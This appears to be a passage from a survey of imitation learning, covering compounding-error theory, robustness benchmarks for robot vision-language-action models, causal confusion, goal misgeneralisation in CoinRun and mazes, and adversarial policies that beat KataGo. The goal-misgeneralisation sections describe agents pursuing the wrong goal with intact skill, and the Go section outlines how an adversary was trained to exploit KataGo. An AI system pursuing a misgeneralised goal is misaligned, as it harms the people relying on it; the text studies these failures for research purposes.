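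Ross and colleagues needed far fewer rounds in their experiments. In *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game, they trained a linear steering rule on a track floating in space, with about 1,000 new examples per round. DAgger's policy almost never fell off after five rounds and never fell off after 15. More laps of expert driving did not improve plain cloning, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy often got stuck against an obstacle, a position that never occurred in the expert's data. DAgger's policies got stuck there too, but the expert labelled those positions with the correct actions, and the policies learned to get out.

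### Why log-loss can remove the quadratic penalty

The quadratic bound treats the error per step, ε, as fixed. In practice, a developer has a fixed number of demonstrations, and a longer demonstration contains more labelled decisions, so ε may fall as the horizon grows.

In 2024, Foster, Block and Misra proved that behaviour cloning avoids the quadratic penalty when training minimises log-loss, the policy uses the same parameters at every step, and the set of policies the learner can represent (its policy class) includes the expert's. Viano, Moulin and colleagues write in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) that, as a result, the apparent gap between cloning and interactive methods such as DAgger disappears when the learner can represent the expert's policy accurately.

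A simplified case shows why. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and the developer has a million candidate policies of this kind, including the expert's. Log-loss is infinite for any candidate that assigns zero probability to a demonstrated action, so training rules out every candidate that disagrees with the expert anywhere in the demonstrations.

Let p be the probability that a candidate disagrees with the expert at least once during a whole run. The candidate survives n demonstrations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e⁻ᵖⁿ. With a million candidates, it follows that with 95% confidence every survivor has

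p ≤ ln(20 × 1,000,000) / n

With 1,000 demonstrations, p is at most 1.7%. Even if a single disagreement ruins the entire run, the average loss is at most 1.7 steps when H is 100 and 3.4 when H is 200, so the bound grows linearly with H. If the only reward is one point for completing the task, the average loss is at most 0.017 points for any horizon.

This argument counts whole runs, so it never multiplies a per-step error by H. It also depends on the policy sharing parameters across steps. If the policy had a separate set of a million options for each step, there would be a million to the power H candidates. The logarithm in the bound would then grow in proportion to H, and the quadratic penalty would return.

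### When the learner cannot represent the expert

Requiring the policy class to include the expert is a strong condition. A small neural network may be unable to reproduce a large one's decisions, and a policy with one camera cannot reproduce the decisions of a driver who also looks in the mirrors. Theorists call a policy class misspecified when it does not include the expert.

When the policy class is misspecified, more demonstrations reduce the error only up to a point. If the best available policy disagrees with the expert on one step in a thousand, ε stays at about 0.001 no matter how many demonstrations the developer collects or how long they are, so the calculation for a fixed ε applies again. Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) proved that in this case log-loss training can fall short of the best policy in the class by a factor that grows with the horizon.

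Viano and colleagues found that querying the expert has a further benefit in this situation. Their method relies on the expert's value function, which gives the expected total reward from taking an action in a state and then following the expert. This function can be much simpler than the expert's policy. For example, if an expert passes obstacles on the left or right according to some complicated habit, a cloned policy has to learn that habit, while a value function only has to record that both sides are equally good.

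Their algorithm, OVI, trains the policy for one step of the task at a time. It runs the policies already trained for earlier steps and asks the expert for actions in the states they reach. It then looks for the value function, among those its model can represent, under which its own actions compare worst with the expert's, and changes its actions to close the gap. Viano and colleagues proved that OVI matches the expert to within any chosen tolerance if the model can represent the expert's value function. The number of queries needed for this guarantee grows with the fifth power of H, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by 16. The theorem therefore shows that the approach is feasible in principle, but not how many queries to plan for in practice.

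They also proved that this benefit requires interaction. If the only assumption is that the model can represent the value function, any method that learns only from recorded demonstrations needs an amount of data that grows with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy. In simulated control tasks, averaged over 50 random seeds, OVI outperformed cloning, DAgger and an offline value-based method. Its lead was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

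### Continuous actions and the two-system argument

In both the quadratic bound and the log-loss result, any difference from the expert's action counts as a mistake. A policy that chooses among a few buttons can match the expert exactly, but one that outputs a steering angle almost never will. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give the example of learning a curve of limited steepness from n exact samples. A learner can reduce its average error to about 1/n and still have zero probability of being exactly right. In that case ε is 1, and the quadratic bound is useless. Dividing the angles into bins makes exact matches possible again, but the resulting rounding errors can also compound.

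For continuous actions, the key question is how quickly small errors grow. Simchowitz and colleagues studied this in stable systems, where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when nobody controls the system and when the expert does. They found that imitation errors can grow exponentially even under these seemingly favourable conditions.

Their proof uses two systems that the learner cannot tell apart. In a small version, the state has two coordinates, x and y. The policy can add a push to each, and without any push the systems evolve as follows:

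- System 1: next x = 1.5x + 0.75y, and next y = −0.75x
- System 2: next x = −0.875x + 0.75y, and next y = 0

Both are stable. In system 1, a large x makes y negative, and the negative y then pulls x back.

In the demonstrations, x starts at 0, and the expert keeps it there by applying a push of −0.75y to x. The recordings look the same in both systems. They don't show what to do when x is not 0, where the two experts would respond differently.

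A learner that copies the push of −0.75y cancels the link that made system 1 settle by itself. It must then choose its own response to x. If that response is a push of a times x, the next x is (1.5 + a)x in system 1 and (−0.875 + a)x in system 2. Errors shrink in system 1 only if a is between −2.5 and −0.5, and in system 2 only if a is between −0.125 and 1.875. These ranges don't overlap, so the error grows in at least one system. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, multiplies the size of the error by about 1.19 per step in both systems, so an error of 0.001 reaches 1 after about 40 steps.

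In the full construction, the first error in x comes from another region of the state space, where the expert's actions follow a curve that the learner can only approximate. The resulting theorem is that, for some stable systems, the error in a rollout of H steps is at least on the order of 1.05ᴴ times the best achievable error on the demonstrations, up to a limit that depends on how abruptly the policy can change. That factor is about 130 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200.

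The theorem applies to policies that have no memory, change smoothly with the state, and have the same amount of randomness everywhere. Policies trained with squared error and Gaussian policies with a fixed width usually meet these conditions. The theorem holds for any training method that uses only the demonstrations. If the system is unstable without control, the factor can be 2ᴴ for every kind of policy. At that rate, an error of one millionth of the task's scale grows to the full scale in about 20 steps.

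The argument depends on the learner not knowing how the system responds to actions. A learner that knew this could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable. Simchowitz and colleagues show that such a policy's rollout error is at most a constant times its error on the demonstrations, for any horizon. Stability limits how much errors build up, as recoverability does for DAgger. For example, if each step leaves 90% of a disturbance, the effects of a disturbance of size 1 add up to at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

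### Richer policies and more varied demonstrations

In stable systems, a policy can escape this particular construction if it lacks any one of the three properties. For instance, a policy with memory could identify the system in the example by not responding to x for one step. Without a response, x would grow by half in system 1 and change sign in system 2. The policy could then choose a suitable response.

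Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated their difficult stable system. As training went on, the cloned policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell while its error in rollouts rose. Random actions did better than every learned policy, because the system settles when left alone. A diffusion policy did better than squared-error regression, and one that executed chunks of actions did better still. The expert always took the same action in the same state, so the diffusion policy's advantage did not come from multiple peaks in the demonstrations. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' robot benchmarks, where flow policies kept an advantage over regression on demonstrations without human variation, though the simulated system was designed to make regression fail.

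Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that two common practices prevent errors from growing exponentially more generally. The first is action chunking, which works if the system is stable without feedback from the policy. The policy does not react to the current state while a chunk is running, so it cannot amplify a deviation, and the system's own stability shrinks the deviation if the chunk is long enough.

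Many robot arms meet the condition because the policy often outputs a target position and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there, correcting small disturbances without input from the policy. A car steered by angle does not meet it, because a car that points slightly off its lane keeps drifting until someone corrects the steering. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect long chunks to prevent compounding errors in driving.

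The second practice works even when the system is unstable on its own, provided the expert can stabilise it. During some demonstrations, the developer adds random noise to the actions the system carries out, but records the actions the expert intended. The noise pushes the system slightly off course, and the expert's next actions show how to return. This works because a policy's errors also enter the system through its actions, so the noise pushes the system in the same directions as those errors would. Pomerleau's shifted road images served a similar purpose, but a formula supplied their corrections, whereas noisy demonstrations record the expert's own corrections from states the vehicle actually reached.

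This guarantee holds without the repeated rounds of expert labelling that DAgger needs. On a simulated running robot, Zhang and colleagues found that strong enough noise matched more elaborate iterative methods. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger could do worse than noise, because its early policies performed so badly that the states they reached were of little use. However, adding noise to a real car's steering could be dangerous, and the theorem does not account for this practical risk.

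Simchowitz and colleagues had already proved that ordinary cloning avoids exponential error growth if the expert keeps the system stable and the expert's own states are spread smoothly in every direction. Zhang and colleagues' result requires less, because the noise does not have to reach every direction in the state space.

### Why the results are compatible

The bounds differ because they hold different things fixed and give the learner different information.

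| Setting | Main assumptions | Extra cost over H steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning with a fixed error ε per step | Mistakes may be permanent | At most εH² |
| DAgger | The expert labels the policy's own states and can recover at cost u | At most uεH plus a constant |
| Cloning with log-loss on n demonstrations | Exact matches are possible, parameters are shared, the class includes the expert | At most proportional to H/n |
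| Cloning with continuous actions in a stable system | Simple policy, unknown system, only the expert's usual states | Up to a ceiling, can grow like 1.05ᴴ |
| The same in an unstable system | Any policy | Up to a ceiling, can grow like 2ᴴ |
| Action chunks or noisy demonstrations | The system is stable by itself, or the expert stabilises it | No exponential growth |

The log-loss result is consistent with the quadratic bound because ε falls when longer demonstrations supply more labels. The exponential result is consistent with both, since they remain true for continuous actions but are uninformative when the probability of an exact match is close to zero. Chunking the policy's actions and adding noise to the demonstrations each remove an assumption that an exponential lower bound depends on.

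The exponential results are also worst cases, showing that simple cloning fails on some systems that researchers built to make it fail. Cars that steer themselves back on straight roads are evidence that many everyday tasks are easier. To assess a particular robot, a developer can test whether it settles by itself after a push and whether the demonstrations include recoveries.

### Changes in the world

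In all of these theorems, the environment is the same in training and in use. The system responds to actions in the same way, tasks start from the same range of situations, and the expert's choices remain correct. The theorems therefore cover only the distribution shift caused by the policy's own actions. DAgger, for example, adds data from states that the policy reaches on the training roads, but if there was no fog during training, the data will not include driving in fog.

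The theorems convert a known error rate into an expected loss, but they can't predict the error rate in new conditions. Suppose fog raises a policy's error rate from 0.001 to 0.05 per step. Over 100 steps, the expected loss rises from 0.1 steps to 5 if the policy undoes each mistake at once, and from 4.9 to 81 if mistakes are permanent. Someone has to measure the 0.05 in fog. Ice is a different problem because it changes how the car responds to steering, so a policy that corrected its drift on dry tarmac may make a skid worse.

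In *Stable-BC*, Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues (2024) handle part of this problem by separating the robot's state from the state of its environment. In their air hockey experiment, the robot's state is the position of its paddle, and the environment's state is the angle and speed of the puck. They add a penalty during training that makes the paddle's motion converge towards the demonstrated motions. When the robot has no model of how the puck behaves, they have to assume a limit on how far the puck's motion departs from the demonstrations. Their bound on the paddle's drift is proportional to that limit, so a puck that moves very differently can still leave the paddle far from where it should be.

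## Simulated tests on unseen levels and altered scenes

The theorems on compounding errors take a policy's error rate in new conditions as given, but researchers can measure it in a simulator. They train a policy in one set of environments, run it in others that differ in a known way, and compare the two success rates. Some use the same generator to make the training and test environments, while others change one feature of a familiar scene.

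### Unseen levels in video games

Researchers used to test game-playing agents mostly on the levels the agents had trained on, so a high score could come from memory alone. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) used separate levels for training and testing. Their game, CoinRun, generates each level from a number. The character starts at the far left and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. The team trained agents by reinforcement learning on between 100 and 16,000 levels, always for 256 million steps, and then tested them on new levels with no further training. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

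| Training levels | Three-layer network: training levels | Three-layer network: new levels | Deeper network: training levels | Deeper network: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly all of those levels but failed a third of the new ones. For the deeper network, the gap between training and new levels shrank from 33 percentage points at 100 training levels to about 2 at 4,000. The number of levels needed depends on the game. In a maze game where the agent saw only the cells around it, an agent trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those mazes and 68% of new ones. The gap closed only at 128,000 training mazes.

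Cobbe and colleagues also tried to narrow the gap between performance on training levels and unseen levels while training on just 500 levels. Penalising large network weights and covering random patches of the image both helped. Adding randomness to the agent's actions helped more, perhaps because it pushes the agent off its usual route, much as noise does in demonstrations.

In December 2019 the same group released Procgen, a set of 16 generated games in which agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. By 2019, agents trained on unlimited levels could nearly solve CoinRun, so games of this type are now mainly useful for measuring how well an algorithm learns from a limited number of levels. They test agents only on new levels from the training distribution. In CoinRun the coin is always at the far right, so a policy that seeks the coin gets the same score as one that simply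 runs right. Only a version with the coin moved can distinguish the two policies.

### Seven changes to a familiar scene

On LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household tasks for robots, many vision-language-action models succeed more than 90% of the time. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks repeat the training tasks, with the same instructions, objects and backgrounds. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to see.

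Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, altered LIBERO's 40 tasks in seven ways:

- **Camera:** the camera that views the whole scene moves back, circles the scene or tilts.
- **Starting pose:** the arm begins with different joint angles.
- **Instruction:** the wording becomes longer or more indirect, so that a plate becomes "the flat surface used for holding food".
- **Light:** the colour, direction, highlights or shadows change.
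- **Background:** the walls or work surface have a new texture.
- **Noise:** the images contain blur, fog or distortion.
- **Layout:** extra objects appear, or the target object is in a new place.

They generated 14,000 altered tasks and discarded those that all or most of their trial models solved, which left 10,030. The table gives each model's success rate on these tasks, in per cent, alongside its score on ordinary LIBERO. The changes are listed from the lowest average score to the highest.

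| Model | Unaltered | All altered tasks | Camera | Starting pose | Noise | Layout | Instruction | Light | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 15.6 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 15.2 | 28.5 | 23.0 | 8.1 | 34.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.6 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 75.8 | 74.2 | 79.5 | 88.7 | 93.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 55.8 | 10.4 | 38.7 | 49.9 | 69.9 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 93.6 |
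| OpenVLA-OFT trained on all tasks jointly | 97.6 | 67.9 | 55.6 | 21.7 | 78.6 | 68.7 | 81.0 | 92.7 | 91.0 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 68.4 | 55.2 | 31.2 | 73.5 | 74.2 | 77.6 | 88.4 | 91.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 53.6 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 79.0 | 68.9 | 58.8 | 85.0 | 81.4 |
| π0-Fast | 85.5 | 61.6 | 65.1 | 21.6 | 74.4 | 68.8 | 61.0 | 73.2 | 73.2 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 39.0 | 2.2 | 37.0 | 12.8 | 62.1 | 65.1 | 45.7 | 58.6 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 42.9 | 1.8 | 46.2 | 21.2 | 31.9 | 69.6 | 69.0 | 81.0 |
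| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 25.0 | 0.1 | 27.9 | 10.9 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 43.7 | 17.1 |

Changes to the camera and starting pose lowered success rates the most. Discarding easy tasks explains little of this, because π0 had already fallen from 94.2% to 15.8% with a moved camera and to 6.6% with a changed starting pose in the first round of tests, before the easy tasks were discarded. Compounding errors can put the arm in similarly unfamiliar poses.

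A second camera on the robot's wrist explains much of the difference between models. Moving the scene camera doesn't change the wrist camera's view. With the scene camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT scored 56.4%, while a version without the wrist camera scored 10.4%. The wrist camera may also explain why lighting affects some models so little. When Fei and colleagues replaced the scene camera's images with black frames, three models still succeeded between 43% and 67% of the time. When both cameras' images were black, success was close to zero.

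Fei and colleagues also attribute robustness to varied training data, citing π0 and π0-Fast as examples. The scores support this only weakly, because the two models differ mainly in how they represent actions, yet with a moved camera one scored 13.8% and the other 65.1%.

The layout scores combine the effects of adding extra objects and moving the target object. Extra objects barely affected several of the models, but moving the target caused large drops in their scores. These models had evidently learned to ignore clutter, but may have learned where the target usually is instead of how to find it.

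### Blank instructions and swapped targets

Rewording the instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT's performance relatively little, which could mean that the model can handle paraphrases or that it makes little use of the words. To find out which, Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank. The model did about as well as before on LIBERO's Object tasks, in which the arm puts a named grocery item in a basket, but much worse on the Long tasks, which have several stages.

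Fei and colleagues then changed the goal. In a scene where the training instruction was to pick up the alphabet soup, the new instruction named the tomato sauce, which was also within reach. Success fell almost to zero, and in nearly all the runs they examined, the arm carried out the original task. If every training scene comes with a single instruction, the model can predict the expert's action from the image alone, so behaviour cloning does not train it to use the words.

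OpenVLA-OFT seems to use its instructions when it needs them to identify the task, but in those cases it handles new wording badly. In Fei and colleagues' tests with reworded instructions, it succeeded on 99.0% of Object tasks but only 53.2% of Goal tasks, which all take place in the same scene, so the image does not show which task to do. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models tend to ignore instructions completely, but these scores suggest that their conclusion is too strong.

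Zhou and colleagues found the same behaviour in OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5. Given a meaningless string of letters, a model still put the salad dressing in the basket. When the researchers removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper on the empty spot. These are single examples, but the team also measured the effect of moving objects, with 50 runs per task. OpenVLA and π0 failed every time once the object was more than 0.2 simulator distance units from its usual place, while the limit for π0.5 was about 0.4. On the Goal tasks with moved objects, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time and the other two never did, although all three had seemed similar on ordinary LIBERO.

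LIBERO-PRO also includes a small test of compositional generalisation. A model could put a bowl on the stove or turn the stove on as separate tasks, but it consistently failed when one instruction combined both tasks.

### Two changes at once

Fei and colleagues also applied six of their changes to OpenVLA-OFT in pairs, with 2,000 runs for each pair. Write s for the success rate. By their measure, two changes make each other worse if

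s(both) × s(neither) < s(first only) × s(second only)

The success rate was 57.3% when only the camera was moved and 39.1% when only the starting pose was changed. If the two effects were independent, and assuming 97.1% success on unaltered tasks, the expected rate with both changes would be 57.3% × 39.1% / 97.1% = 23.1%. The measured rate was 19.1%.

The same calculation gives a shortfall of between 3 and 13 points for all 15 pairs, and 12 of the interactions were statistically significant. The largest shortfall was for a new background with a moved camera, where independence predicts 50.6% and the model scored 37.7%. The scores for single changes predict most of the loss, so Fei and colleagues seem to go too far when they conclude from these results that generalisation is "intrinsically non-decomposable". But predictions from those scores are too high, so a developer who tests each change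 separately will be somewhat too optimistic about combined changes.

### How scores rose

The most direct remedy is to train on altered scenes. Fei and colleagues replayed LIBERO's recorded actions in scenes with new cameras, lighting, textures, noise, wording and extra objects, and kept the runs that still succeeded, which gave them more than 20,000 demonstrations. After further training on these, the jointly trained OpenVLA-OFT rose from 67.9% to 79.5% on the full benchmark, and from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera. The new data contained no changed starting poses, and on those the model reached only 30.3%, up from 21.7%. The model had trained with moved cameras, though not in the exact test positions, so the 92.8% is evidence about camera positions similar to those in its training data.

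In 2026, other groups raised scores using only ordinary LIBERO demonstrations. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, added a second training task to policies they call JAM. A separate, frozen network converts a later camera image from the same demonstration, typically 16 steps ahead, into a list of numbers. The policy must predict both these numbers and the expert's action from the current image. After training, the developers discard the part that predicts the numbers, so the robot needs no extra computation.

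JAM was tested on a fixed set of 1,506 tasks, 15% of LIBERO-Plus, with one run per task. A policy built on an image-editing model scored 61.4% when it learned only actions, 65.3% when it also learned to generate the future image, and 80.0% when it learned to predict numbers describing that image along with actions. Predicting the numbers for the current image gave 69.7%, so most of the gain came from predicting the future.

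The highest score, 81.1%, came from a policy built on Qwen3.5-2B, a small vision-language model. Without the extra task, the same policy scored 77.0%, well above the 69.6% of the best ordinary model in Fei and colleagues' tests. Most of the improvement over the 2025 results must therefore have another source, such as the newer pretrained model. The extra task raised success with new backgrounds from 54.8% to 81.7% but lowered it with changed starting poses from 68.0% to 61.4%. With 1,506 runs, chance can move an overall score by about two points either way, so JAM's 81.1% and the retrained OpenVLA-OFT's 79.5% on the full benchmark are too close to rank.

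In *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used all 10,030 tasks. Their policy, FlowMem, stores its internal states from successful runs. In a new run, it retrieves stored fragments that match the current situation, joins them and adjusts them to the current image before choosing actions. It scored 77.3%, compared with 73.2% for a similar policy without the memory. Nearly all the gain was on the Spatial and Long tasks. A version that retrieved fragments from only one earlier run scored 76.5%, so joining fragments from several runs, the most distinctive part of the method, added less than a percentage point on this benchmark.

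### Unseen kitchens, tasks and objects

LIBERO-Plus alters scenes that the policy knows, whereas RoboCasa365, a kitchen simulator, can test a policy in rooms it has never seen. In *RoboCasa365*, Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues (2026) used it to run an experiment similar to CoinRun's. They trained a vision-language-action model, GR00T N1.5, on simple tasks in 5, 25 or 2,500 kitchens and tested it in ten others. Its success rates were 29.6%, 39.6% and 44.7%, respectively. The sets of 5 and 25 kitchens both had five floor plans, so the first gain came entirely from more varied fittings and textures. The second gain is small for a hundredfold increase in kitchens, and part of it may be chance because each score is based on only about 500 runs.

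New tasks were much harder than new rooms. Nasiriany and colleagues trained four models on 300 tasks and tested them in kitchens from the training set. The best model, GR00T N1.5, succeeded in 43.0% of single-skill tasks, 9.6% of multi-step tasks it had trained on, and 4.4% of multi-step tasks it had not trained on. The other three succeeded in about 1% of the untrained multi-step tasks. These tasks recombine skills such as opening a door and moving an object, so the low scores show weak compositional generalisation. But the models also failed most of the multi-step tasks they had trained on, so much of the difficulty comes from the length of the tasks.

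Training on a wider range of tasks made new ones easier to learn. Given 50 demonstrations of each new multi-step task, the model succeeded 11.2% of the time with no earlier training in the simulator, 23.8% after training on 50 other tasks and 32.3% after 300. When Nasiriany and colleagues added 1,615 hours of machine-generated demonstrations of 60 simple tasks, the success rate fell to 22.7%. They attribute the drop to the uneven quality of the generated data.

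They also altered the inputs of their best-trained model. Its success rate on the multi-step tasks it had practised fell from 40.6% to 38.3% with reworded instructions, 28.8% with moved cameras and 27.9% with changed starting joint angles. As in LIBERO-Plus, changes to the camera and starting pose lowered success the most.

MolmoSpaces is the largest of these test sets, with more than 230,000 indoor scenes and 130,000 object models. In *MolmoSpaces*, Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) used these scenes to test published policies exactly as released. The π models in the test had learned mainly from real robots, so every simulated room was new to them. Newer models did better than older ones, but a differently worded instruction, a different starting pose or a partly blocked camera could still cause a large drop in performance. Because a failure means little if the task is impossible, Kim and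 colleagues checked that the robot could complete every test task.

### How far a simulated score can be trusted

Kim and colleagues also compared simulated and real success rates for picking up, opening and closing objects, and found a correlation of 0.96. A policy that does better in their simulator therefore tends to do better on a real robot. The two success rates can still differ, since the correlation would be 1 even if every policy succeeded half as often in reality as in simulation.

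Simulation's main strength is isolating causes. Fei and colleagues could black out one camera at a time. They could also do 2,000 runs for each pair of changes, which would take months on a real arm.

The weakness of these tests is that their designers decide what changes and by how much. In LIBERO-Plus, π0 succeeded in 68.9% of tasks with an altered layout, while in LIBERO-PRO it failed completely once the target had moved far enough. An overall score also depends on the mix of changes. OpenVLA-OFT scored 69.6% on LIBERO-Plus, but would have scored about 91% if the benchmark contained only new lighting and backgrounds in equal numbers, and about 44% if it contained only moved cameras and new starting poses. Neither mix reflects how often such changes occur in a home or factory. None of the seven changes in LIBERO-Plus affects friction or an object's weight, so a high score is no evidence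 that a policy can lift a heavier pan or hold a wet glass.

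## Experiments that show which cues a policy relies on

In training, a robot arm that ignores its instruction, or a CoinRun agent that always runs to the right, can do as well as one that follows the intended rule. If two rules agree on every training example, the data can't determine which one the network learns, so that depends on which is easier to learn. Held-out examples from the same source don't show which rule it learned, because the rules agree there too. An experimenter can find out by testing the policy in a situation where the two rules lead to different actions.

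### Causal confusion and the brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. The first network's images show the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second network gets the same images with the dashboard covered. The first learns to brake when the light is on and drives badly. The second has to rely on events on the road, such as a pedestrian stepping out, and drives well.

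Held-out error misses the problem. Suppose the driver brakes for three seconds once a minute, the camera takes ten images a second, and the light lags one image behind the pedal. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong in only two of every 600 images, once when braking starts and once when it ends. But a car that follows this rule never brakes, because the light comes on only after the car has begun to brake.

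Causal confusion occurs when a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but did not cause it. An extra input can make this worse because the policy may use it to learn another rule that fits the recordings.

De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the observations in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, it appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. They trained policies with and without this addition, using the same architecture and demonstrations, and all reached near-zero error on held-out examples. The policies given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward as the others, or never earned it. In Pong, the policy given the previous action had lower held-out error but played worse.

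They also cite a comparison of two driving policies in a realistic video game, one of which was also given the car's recent path. The policy with this extra input predicted held-out expert actions better, but it covered 46% less distance and averaged nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4, with wide variation).

Their remedy is to find the true causes by experiment:

1. Describe each observation by n separate features, and train one policy that can act on any subset of them by hiding a random subset in each training example.
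2. Run this policy with different subsets and record the total reward of each run. Alternatively, ask the expert what to do in states where the subsets lead to very different actions.
3. Use linear regression to estimate whether each feature helps, and keep the ones that do.

The n features have 2ⁿ subsets, but the regression needs only one score per feature. In the two control tasks, the version that uses rewards identified the right features within tens of runs. The version that asks the expert needed far fewer answers than DAgger, which took hundreds in one task and tens of thousands in the other to reach similar rewards.

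The method works less well when the features are not separate. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the features of one control task, the return after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165. For the Atari games, they first had to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, which itself lowered performance somewhat. They tested the method only on tasks in which they had planted the misleading cue. Running trial policies to see which earns the most reward would be dangerous on a real road.

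Researchers disagree about whether the problem is causal. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes it to covariate shift caused by feedback from the policy's own actions. The two accounts seem compatible, because the link between the light and braking came from the expert's driving and no longer holds when the policy drives.

### Copying the previous action

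A driver's steering and braking change little from one tenth of a second to the next. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) explains that a policy can therefore predict the next action by copying the previous one, if its inputs reveal what that was. In the copycat problem, a policy can work out its last action from its recent observations and repeat it. In the related inertia problem, a policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. If a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light, "stay still" is the right prediction for 299 of 300 images, and wrong only when the car has to move off.

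*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats such cases as hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded factor influences two things and makes one look like the cause of the other. For example, a hazard on the road leads to both the braking and the brake light. This suggests that the policy needs to see the hazard, but seeing it may not be enough, because copying the brake light can still be the easier rule to learn.

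### The moved coin

Reinforcement learning has a similar problem with goals. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels where the only reward was for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end. When they placed the coin at random in new levels, the agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

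The share of coins collected can hide this behaviour, because the coin often lies in the agent's path. In *CoinRun* (2023), which repeats the experiment, the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.5%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues also found that moving the coin to a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it by accident about half the time in those levels, it misses the reward in only about 1% of the training set, so a small difference in reward was enough to favour the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was also enough, and that the agent then found coins anywhere.

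In a maze, an agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner during training went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When Langosco and colleagues spread the cheese over a region around the corner during training, the agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. An agent heading for the corner would still end up near the cheese, which may be why a little variation had less effect in mazes.

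"Run right" was a guess about what the CoinRun agent had learned, since "go to the end wall" fits the same behaviour. To test which was right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent ran through it in all 114 runs that reached it. However, the critic, a part of the network that predicts future reward during training, gave its highest value to positions beside the wall, so the policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin.

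### Wrong goals and lost skill

An agent that runs past the coin still has the skills it learned but uses them to reach the wrong place. This is goal misgeneralisation, which differs from loss of skill, where an agent in a new situation gets stuck or dies. Training on more levels can improve the agent's skills without correcting its goal.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation formally by comparing two explanations of a trajectory, that the policy is pursuing some reward or that it is following an arbitrary rule linking what it sees to what it does. A policy has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little of the intended reward but the first explanation fits better. On a small grid, a path that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with 7% for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. But the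 researchers scripted these paths themselves. The calculation is also impractical for large environments, and the label for CoinRun is based on watching what the agent does.

The distinction matters because skill can make a wrong goal more harmful. A delivery robot that loses its skills may stop in the corridor, while one that keeps them but has the wrong goal may open doors and take a lift to deliver medicine to the wrong ward.

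### Adversarial opponents in Go

In the coin experiments, people chose the situation in which the two rules led to different actions. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to search for such situations automatically in games against KataGo. KataGo is the strongest publicly available program for Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. It learned by playing against itself, combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves, and plays far better than any human.

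The attacking program, or adversary, played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but could not see the network's parameters. When KataGo played without search, the first adversary got it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. A hand-written rule about passing stopped this attack completely.

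A second adversary then found a deeper weakness. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, it forms a group of stones for KataGo to surround, and then encircles the surrounding stones. KataGo misjudges the danger to its ring of stones, often estimating its chance of winning at above 99% until one move before it loses them. Training this adversary took 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, which is already enough for superhuman play, and 72% of 50 games when it examined ten million.

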